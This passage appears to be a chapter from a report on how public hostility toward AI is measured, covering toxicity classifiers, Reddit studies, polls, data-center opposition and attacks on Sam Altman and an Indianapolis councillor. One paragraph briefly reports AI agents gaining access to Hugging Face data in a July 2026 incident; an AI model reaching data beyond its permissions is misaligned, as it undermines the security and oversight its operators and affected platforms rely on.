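Suppose Ruth, the Ohio bookkeeper, posts: "The chatbot made a terrible error and the company ignored my complaint." A program might count "terrible", "error", "ignored" and "complaint" as negative. Those are four of the 12 words, so the post scores −0.33, which is extremely negative. Someone else posts: "Somebody should pay the founder a visit at home tonight." This contains no negative words and scores zero. The program has rated a customer's complaint as far more negative than a possible threat.

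A program that only counts words also misses their meaning in context. Robertson and colleagues used a word list that counts "pretty" as positive, whether a headline describes a pretty child or a pretty bad idea. It was the second most common positive word in their Upworthy headlines. In one headline, the program counted the "kind" in "kind of important" as positive. Mistakes like these partly cancel out over 50,000 headlines, but more data would not stop a program from confusing criticism with hostility.

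Newer programs are designed to judge the meaning of a whole passage, but some do little better than older ones. For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three researchers labelled 766 Reddit posts by hand. They marked a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Criticism of AI or of a company did not count unless it was rude or insulting. By this standard, 112 posts, or 15%, were toxic. The researchers sometimes disagreed at first, so even people can find it hard to tell criticism from abuse.

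They then tested ten programs on the same posts. Two of the programs compared each post with definitions of "toxic" and "non-toxic" and chose whichever was closer in meaning. More than 80% of the posts these two labelled toxic were not toxic. One would have classed about three-quarters of the sample as toxic, five times the true share. The best program was a language model given the full definitions and rules. Of the posts it flagged, 73% were toxic, and it found 79% of all the toxic posts. A news story about "hate" on social media could therefore depend almost entirely on which program the researchers used.

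### Anger on social media

Zhang and colleagues used the best program to study how people argue about AI on Reddit, a site that divides discussion into communities with their own rules. They collected 931,640 posts from November 2022 to June 2026 and analysed about 336,000 of them after removing deleted, duplicate and very short ones. The posts came from 21 communities devoted to supporting, opposing or arguing about AI, and from four large ones for general discussion of AI.

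| Type of community | Toxic posts (%) | Main targets (% of toxic posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 35.6 | People who oppose AI (67.2) |
| Anti-AI | 29.1 | People who support or use AI (46.5) |
| Mixed | 24.7 | Both sides about equally |
| General | 4.4 | AI systems and companies (67.5) |

Supporters of AI were at least as hostile as its opponents, though the difference between them could be due to chance. People in both camps mostly insulted each other. A reader might take an abusive thread about AI as evidence that the public hates the technology, even though much of the abuse came from its supporters.

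In the general communities, toxic attacks on AI systems or companies made up only about 3% of all posts. This figure doesn't measure the share of the public that is hostile, because people who join a forum about ChatGPT are probably more interested in AI than most. The true level of abuse on Reddit may be higher, because Zhang and colleagues did not analyse comments, where many arguments take place, and moderators had probably deleted some of the worst posts.

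The number of analysed posts in communities devoted to the conflict grew from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. The share of posts that were toxic rose only from 24% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then remained fairly stable. Someone who followed these communities would have seen far more abuse in 2026 than in 2023, mostly because there were more posts, and might have concluded that people were getting angrier.

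#### Readers overestimate outrage

Readers may also see more anger in a post than its writer felt. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) used software to detect outrage in political tweets as people posted them. They messaged the writers within 15 minutes to ask how outraged they had been when they wrote the tweets. Other people judged the writers' outrage from the tweets. The studies involved 333 writers and 650 observers, according to PsyPost's *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets*.

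The observers consistently saw more outrage than the authors reported feeling. They did not overestimate happiness, so they weren't just exaggerating every emotion. The effect was stronger among people who spent more time on social media to learn about politics, a group that probably includes many journalists. In further experiments, Brady and colleagues found that people who overestimated individuals' outrage then overestimated the outrage of the whole network and thought the two political sides disliked each other more.

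Carriere, who checked the work for the Institute for Replication, found a data-processing error that had duplicated some observations. After correcting it, he still reproduced all the reported effects. This confirms the calculations but isn't a new experiment. The people who wrote the tweets may have played down their anger when a researcher asked about it, in which case the observers were more accurate than they seem. Nobody has shown that the effect is equally large for posts about AI.

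#### How a few people can dominate a discussion

Suppose 1,000 people discuss AI online. Fifty are furious and post 20 times a month each, while the other 950 are calm and post once a month. The furious people are 5% of the group but write 1,000 of the 1,950 posts, or 51%. If the site also promotes posts that get strong reactions, their share of what people see will be even larger.

Real discussions are usually less extreme. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* notes that, in some studies, a small proportion of posts are hateful, though these can still be influential. People also consider online political conversations far more hostile than offline ones.

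Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, found that offline events caused all the major shifts in hostility on Twitter during the 2020 US election year. The most hostile networks magnified the effect, but the events also drew in users who had shown no earlier inclination to be hostile. Mass layoffs that a company blamed on AI could similarly increase hostility, partly by drawing in new people with a specific grievance.

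### Is the backlash a loud minority?

Some defenders of AI conclude from this kind of research that the backlash comes mostly from a loud minority. In *Dream Machine*, a book about AI in the creative industries, Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) say that the evidence "overwhelmingly" supports this explanation over a broad consensus. They think that journalists and algorithms largely manufacture the panic, while a silent majority uses AI. Woodbridge runs a British studio that uses AI tools in production, so he has an interest in the answer. But he has also seen the industry's arguments about AI first-hand, and elsewhere the book treats many artists' complaints as legitimate.

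Their evidence for the claim is weak. They cite research on Twitter that separates a vocal minority from a silent majority, but people who say nothing online may still have a low opinion of AI. They also cite international surveys. In Stanford University's AI Index, the share of people across 26 countries who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 52% in 2022 to 55%, and Axios reported a further rise to 59% in 2025. These averages aren't evidence that American critics are few, because they include countries where people like AI much more than Americans do.

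Woodbridge and O'Hare's other main evidence is about two films from 2024. Online critics called for a boycott of *Late Night with the Devil* because it contained three AI-generated images, and mocked AI-generated posters for *Civil War*. Both films sold well, which is good evidence that the boycott failed. But many ticket buyers had probably never heard of the dispute, and a person can dislike AI images and still see a horror film that contains three of them. Ticket sales also don't measure what people think of AI in offices or schools.

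The same part of the book includes contrary evidence from an annual survey of video game developers. The share with a negative view of generative AI rose from 18% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, while the share using it rose from 31% to 36%. Most of these developers came to view the technology negatively even though they know it well and more of them were using it.

American polls show that concern about AI is widespread. Most adults in the ABC News poll called it bad for society. Axios cited a poll in which over 70% thought AI was advancing too quickly, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. It also reported that the share of people with negative views in YouGov's polls had risen from 34% to just over 50% in three years. Pollsters reach many people who never post about AI, so these majorities can't be the result of social media overrepresenting a few angry users.

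The claim that the backlash comes from a loud minority is probably true if "backlash" means rage, but probably false if it means worry. In polls that measured intensity, no more than 29% of Americans gave the most negative answer, and many of them may have been afraid rather than furious. Michael Inzlicht describes people who moralise AI as a loud minority, which is a narrower and better supported claim than saying the same of everyone who objects to AI.

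A man who writes 20 furious posts a month about AI taking jobs is unusually angry, but most Americans share his concern. A company that ignored his posts because of their tone could miss a concern that most of its customers have. Some AI executives seem to have missed it. Executives at several leading companies told Axios that the negative polls surprised them, and the head of a company that makes an AI email assistant said, "We don't really see that."

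### The moral panic argument

Sociologists use the term "moral panic" for public outrage at a supposed threat to society's values that far exceeds the actual harm. Woodbridge and O'Hare apply it to the backlash to defend AI. Luccioni and LaCroix, two critics of the AI industry, use it for a different purpose in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (November 2026). They start from graffiti with that slogan and argue that anger at "AI" in general helps the companies that protesters oppose.

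Luccioni and LaCroix first argue that "AI" does not refer to any single thing. It can mean a method, a chatbot, a data center or a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. At protests they found posters of killer robots and surveillance cameras alongside figures on how much water chatbots use. A claim about one of these may not be true of another. For example, technology executives say AI will help solve climate change, but Luccioni and LaCroix point out that the programs most useful for climate research are usually far smaller than the language models for which companies are building data centers.

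They also argue that people who blame "AI" treat it as a single being with a will, and so pay less attention to the companies and executives who make the decisions. Their example is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents developed by OpenAI gained access to data held by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They think that talk of "rogue" agents made a company's security failure look like an unpredictable quirk of the technology.

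Finally, they argue that fear benefits AI companies. Saying that a technology could destroy civilisation makes it sound powerful, which attracts investors. Strict licensing rules may also be easier for large companies to meet than for small competitors. And time spent debating human extinction is time not spent on electricity bills, working conditions and copyright.

In a typical moral panic, as the sociologist Stanley Cohen described it in 1972, the media exaggerate a minor incident, public figures condemn a group that is usually already marginalised, and the authorities respond with restrictions that outlast the panic. With AI, Luccioni and LaCroix say, the people raising the alarm include the heads of AI companies, and the target is a product rather than a group. Panics also spread differently now. *Social media and moral panics* argues that algorithms select posts based on what users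 have clicked on, which can reinforce their fears even without newspaper coverage.

#### Does the label belittle real complaints?

The term "moral panic" implies that people are overreacting, but many complaints about AI are well founded. Someone whose electricity bill has risen by $30 a month because of a data center is not panicking. Luccioni and LaCroix call the anxieties behind the panic "genuine and justified". Much of their paper describes real harms, including pollution from the gas turbines that power data centers, but they argue that people blame the wrong thing.

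That defence makes "moral panic" a doubtful label. A moral panic is partly defined by outrage that exceeds the harm, and if the anxieties are justified, this outrage may not. "Misdirected anger" would describe their view better, but they offer little evidence that most of the anger is misdirected. People who oppose a local data center have chosen a specific target, and pollsters regularly find that Americans judge AI in health care differently from AI in education. A protester who paints "F*ck AI" on a wall may have specific companies in mind that the slogan is too short to name.

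The claim that fear serves the companies is only partly convincing. An executive can profit from a warning that is also true, so we can't judge from the motive whether the danger is real. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves note that some of the field's most respected researchers have warned of an existential risk, and the companies' marketing can't explain all of those warnings.

Public hostility also harms the industry. Axios reported that developers cancelled a record number of data centers in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance, and that analysts at Morgan Stanley considered public opposition a serious constraint on building more. Luccioni and LaCroix could reply that this supports their case, because people who object to a particular building put more pressure on a company than people who object to "AI". But the two kinds of opposition may be hard to separate. Ruth's neighbours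 might come to a meeting about electricity bills because they had read a headline about hatred of AI and concluded that they were not alone.

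## What people do: use, protest, voting and violence

Ruth's neighbours could use ChatGPT to prepare what they say at that meeting. What people do is a useful check on what they tell pollsters, but it can also mislead. People use products they dislike and oppose buildings for reasons that have little to do with their feelings about the owner. Violence is so rare that it shows almost nothing about the average person.

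### Using AI while disliking it

In February 2026, 49% of American adults used AI chatbots and 24% did so every day, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults. Other pollsters got similar figures. In NBC's March poll, 56% of voters had used a platform such as ChatGPT. Among Gallup's respondents aged 14 to 29, 51% used AI every week.

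AI use has risen but approval hasn't, which suggests that people don't use AI only because they approve of it. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults who told Pew they used ChatGPT rose from 18% to 44%, though a change in the question makes the comparison rough. The share who felt more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both years. Younger adults are more likely than older adults both to use ChatGPT and to expect AI to have a negative effect on society. Among adults under 50, 57% use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults, and 48% of those under 30 expect a negative effect, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

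Many people use AI despite a specific worry about it. In Pew's survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, so at least 20% must have both held that view and used chatbots.

Some people have little choice about using AI. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work, whether by choice or because their employers told them to. A student whose classmates use chatbots to finish essays in half the time may feel similar pressure. Search engines also put AI summaries above their ordinary results. About 60% of adults said they read these summaries, and another 10% weren't sure whether they ever had, which suggests that much AI use involves little deliberate choice.

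Others use AI because it helps them. In the same survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, roughly six in ten users thought they had become more productive. People can believe AI helps their own work and still have a low opinion of what it does to the country. Similarly, a commuter who thinks the city has too many cars may still drive every day, because giving up her own car would make her late for work without noticeably reducing traffic.

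Most critics of AI use it, though less than other people do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adult citizens in June and July. The table breaks down their answers by how much they had used AI in the past month. The share of light users is what remains after subtracting the other two groups.

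| Use of AI in the past month | Share of adults (%) | Expect a negative effect on the country (%) | Oppose new data centers in their area (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 54 | 64 |
| Light | about 45 | 40 | 60 |
| Heavy | 34 | 29 | 60 |

For every 100 adults, about 11 non-users, 18 light users and 10 heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country (the first two columns multiplied together). About seven in ten of these critics had used AI in the past month, including the quarter of all critics who were heavy users.

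Heavier users still had a better opinion of AI after the researchers adjusted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. How much people had heard about AI made no difference after adjusting for use. Perhaps using AI reassures people, or perhaps people who think badly of it avoid it, as those with moral objections tended to do in the study by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues.

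People who don't use AI aren't necessarily boycotting it. A retired man who has nothing against chatbots may never have opened one because he has no use for one.

### Opposition to data centers

Heavy users of AI are almost as likely to oppose a local data center as people who never use AI, even though heavy users think much better of the technology. This suggests that the opposition doesn't come mainly from dislike of AI.

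The opposition has also grown quickly. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of adults opposed new data centers in their area. By June and July, 61% did, including 44% who were strongly opposed, while support had fallen from 21% to 14%. The margin of error for a change between two surveys of this size is about 5 points, so the 12-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. People did not become more pessimistic about AI over the same months. The share who expected it to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, which could easily be chance. Demand for regulation didn't change either, with 68% saying in both surveys that the government had done too little.

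Electricity is one of the main complaints. The Washington Times (2026) reported that data centers' demand for power typically raises utility costs, and Fortune (2026) described communities resisting planned data centers nearby because of the energy the sites would use. Krugman's list of complaints also included land, water and air pollution.

A data center's drawbacks fall mostly on people who live nearby, while its benefits are available anywhere. Ruth's chatbot would work just as well if the company built its data center in another state. She can use AI every day and oppose the local data center without contradicting herself, much as people who fly on holiday can oppose a new runway near their homes. Local drawbacks would also help explain why the opposition crosses party lines. In the summer survey, 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents opposed data centers in their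 area.

Opponents' demands usually fit disagreement better than hatred. Opponents ask officials to refuse a permit, change the zoning or declare a moratorium, a temporary halt to new projects. New York and Texas, which have very different politics, both paused permits for large data centers in 2026. Axios reported that developers cancelled a record number of projects in the first quarter of that year amid local resistance, though developers also drop projects when they can't get finance or a grid connection. People who want a pause so that officials can write better rules are trying to correct the industry, although some campaigners presumably hope the pause will become permanent.

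Opposition to data centers may also reflect more than concern about their local effects. Adults under 30 were the most opposed, at 70%, although they are less likely than older people to own a home that a data center could devalue. Americans also lost confidence in large technology companies between 2025 and 2026. Growing anger at these companies could have increased opposition to their data centers without changing answers to the Annenberg survey's general question, which was about AI's effect on the country. If Jasmine Sun is right that people block data centers because they have no other power over AI, some opponents at zoning meetings are objecting to AI as well as to the building.

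Pollsters could ask opponents of a data center whether they would accept it if the company paid for its own power lines, guaranteed that household bills wouldn't rise and used no local drinking water. People who still refused might hate the company, or they might just want to keep the view from their homes.

#### The dispute in Indianapolis

On July 1, 2026, Indianapolis's Metropolitan Development Commission rejected calls for a moratorium on data centers and moved ahead with a special zoning district for them. Opponents filled the room and lined up to speak at the meeting, which WIBC's *Indy Rejects Data Center Moratorium, Moves Zoning Plan Forward* (2026) described as heated. Just over a week later, City-County Council President Maggie Lewis was planning to propose a moratorium herself. She wanted to give residents, experts and city leaders more time to study the effects, according to *Indianapolis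 Leaders Consider Data Center Halt* (Cruz, 2026).

The opponents were angry, but they waited their turn to speak, and after losing one decision they still had a chance of winning the next. People who expect officials to listen have a reason to keep arguing. Anger can harden when complaints achieve nothing, so a city that ignored every objection might eventually face more serious conflict.

### Voting

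People can also act on their opinions by voting, but a vote for Congress covers dozens of issues. CBS News reported that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters in the November 2026 midterms, but economic issues came first.

Voters who call a data center a "major factor" in their vote may support or oppose it. An electrician who hopes to help build one, for example, may vote for the candidate who wants it. Many voters also trusted neither party to handle AI, so the result does not show what they thought of the technology.

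A city election gives voters a more specific choice, because councillors have taken a position on a particular site. In April, organisers with the Black Church Coalition in Indianapolis warned councillors who seemed to be defying their constituents on data centers to expect a fight at the next election. One of those councillors was Ron Gibson, who had supported a developer's request to rezone land. By December, data centers were fuelling campaigns against Gibson and other incumbents, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026).

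If Gibson lost his seat, data centers would be only one possible reason. A better test would compare all the councillors who supported data centers with those who opposed them. If the supporters' vote share fell by an average of 10 points from the previous election and the opponents' fell by 2, data centers would be a plausible explanation for the difference. Researchers would also need to check whether the two groups differed in party or in the strength of their challengers.

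Voters who remove a councillor from office want different decisions, and many might vote for him again if he changed his position. This differs from the wish to remove a target that psychologists describe as part of hatred.

### Attacks and threats in April 2026

On April 6, 2026, police found bullet holes at Gibson's home and a note that said "No Data Centers". His son was in the house and was not hurt. Gibson said someone had fired 13 rounds, according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence*. CBS News reported that police called the shooting isolated and targeted, that the FBI was helping them investigate, and that they had not identified a suspect. Police had made no arrests as of April 7, according to The Washington Times.

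The note expresses an ordinary opinion, since about half of Americans opposed data centers in their area at the time. Firing at an official's home is an act of hostility whatever the shooter felt, because it threatens him and his family with death for a decision he made in office. But the motive remains uncertain until police identify the shooter, who could hate the AI industry, be furious about one building or have some other quarrel with Gibson.

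Four days later, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to an outside gate but injured nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas the same day. Prosecutors allege that after the attack he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside. The state charges include attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives.

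He pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday reported. At a hearing in April, his public defender, Diamond Ward, had called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The judge considered him a danger to the public and kept him in custody. Ward later said that her client had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

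On July 8, a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for August 19, when prosecutors would have to show that they had enough evidence for a trial. Nobody disputes that the firebombing happened, but as of July 8 no court had decided whether the man was guilty, whether he had intended to kill anyone or how far his illness explained what he did.

A third incident may have had nothing to do with AI. On April 12, San Francisco police investigated possible gunfire from a car that had driven past a house and arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun, according to the department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026). Altman's home was nearby, but OpenAI told Fox News that the incident had no connection to him and that there was no sign anyone had targeted his home. Fortune reported that the pair had allegedly shot at the house but that it was unclear whether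 they were targeting Altman. Axios described the incident as a second attack on his home. Someone who read only the Axios article would count three AI-related attacks in a week, but the evidence supports two.

#### Fear of extinction as a motive

The firebombing is hard to explain as resentment of wealth. Axios repeated a local newspaper's comparison with Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering the chief executive of a health insurer in 2024. But *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that police found a document on the man accused of the firebombing that discussed the risk AI poses to humanity and "our impending extinction". Fear of extinction is a different motive from AI populism, because a person who sincerely expects AI to kill everyone would have the same reason to oppose it if a charity were building it.

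The document also expressed opposition to AI executives and threatened Altman, so its author may have been both afraid of the technology and hostile to the people developing it. If the defence is right about the psychosis, neither motive may explain much. Even an intention to kill would not prove that he felt hatred in Fischer and colleagues' sense, because a man who thinks he is preventing a catastrophe need not believe that the people he attacks are malicious.

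The attack led some people to ask whether apocalyptic warnings about AI encourage violence. Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked people to "try to have fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally". The head of the Future of Life Institute, which warns of AI's dangers, condemned all violence and intimidation. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, said the accused man had no role in the organisation. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group said one had been flagged as ambiguous.

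A warning about AI could be true even if it influenced one unstable person to act violently, and it could also reach millions of people who respond peacefully. In ABC's October poll, 33% of Americans, or more than 80 million adults, saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction. Practically all of them have responded peacefully or done nothing.

#### Why attacks can't measure a public mood

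A single person can carry out an attack, whatever everyone else thinks. To estimate how many people hate the AI industry from the number of attacks, researchers would need to know how often people who hate it turn violent. If one in a million did so each year, two attacks in a year would suggest that about 2 million people hate the industry, or less than 1% of American adults. If one in 10 million did, two attacks would suggest 20 million. Nobody knows the rate, and it probably depends on mental illness, access to weapons and chance as well as on how people feel about AI.

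In April 2026, Axios saw no clear trend in AI-related violence. A few more attacks would alarm the people at risk and justify better protection for executives and local officials, but they could happen even in a year when public opinion of AI improved.

### How surveys inflate support for violence

Surveys can greatly overstate how many people approve of violence. Earlier surveys had found that between 8% and 40% of Americans supported politically motivated violence. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) ran four experiments with 4,904 participants, using more specific questions and checking who was paying attention. Their median estimate of support for partisan violence was 2.9%, compared with a median of 18.5% in the earlier work.

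Part of the difference came from vague questions. If a pollster asks whether "violence" is ever justified, one person may think of murder and another of a shove at a protest. If both say yes, a reader who sees only the total will probably imagine murder. When the question describes a particular act, everyone is judging the same thing.

Because so few people really support violence, even a small number of inattentive respondents can distort estimates of how many do. Some earlier surveys asked respondents how far it was justified for their party to use violence and offered five answers, from "not at all" to "a great deal". If researchers count every answer except "not at all" as support, a person who clicks at random has a four in five chance of being counted as a supporter.

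Suppose 1,000 people take such a survey. One hundred click at random, and 3% of the other 900 support violence. The results would include:

- 80 apparent supporters among the people who clicked at random
- 27 real supporters among the people who read the question

Measured support for violence would be 10.7%, more than three times the true share among attentive respondents. Three-quarters of the apparent supporters would have clicked without reading. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would include more careless respondents too.

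Westwood and colleagues couldn't be sure what inattentive participants thought, so they also calculated an upper limit on support for political violence, which was about 7% even under generous assumptions about those participants. Nearly all participants, including some who had seemed to excuse political violence, wanted people who committed it to face criminal charges.

Follow-up questions can catch other misunderstandings. A respondent who says political violence is sometimes justified may mean self-defence or the American Revolution. Pollsters who ask for an example can separate these people from those who would approve of an attack on a politician today. They should then publish the figures from both before and after the follow-up, since it can also prompt people to retract an opinion they sincerely hold but find embarrassing to explain.

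#### Asking about violence against AI companies

A poll about violence against AI companies would have all of these problems and some of its own. If a pollster asked, "Is violence against AI companies ever justified?", Ruth might say no. Her nephew, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, might imagine engineers about to switch on a machine that will kill everyone, and say yes. Another respondent might say yes while thinking of people who damage empty driverless taxis, which is a crime but very different from attacking a person. A headline that counted both of them as supporters of violence would mislead readers about what each meant.

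A better survey question would describe one act and who or what it harmed. A pollster could tell one random group of respondents that a man broke the windows of an AI company's empty office at night, and ask whether they approved. A second group could read about a man who injured a security guard at the same office, and a third about an identical attack on a bank. Everyone would then answer a factual question about the story, to identify people who hadn't read it, and say whether the man should face charges. If approval was equally high for the bank, the result would show a general tolerance of violence and very little about AI.

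The choice of sample would also matter, because opt-in surveys are least accurate for young adults, the group whose opinion of AI has worsened most in recent years. If an opt-in survey found shockingly high support for violence among them, the figure would be easy to believe but would probably be wrong.

If the true level of support were 3%, even a careful poll of 1,000 people would include only about 30 supporters, too few to show how they differed from everyone else in age, politics or reasons for opposing AI.
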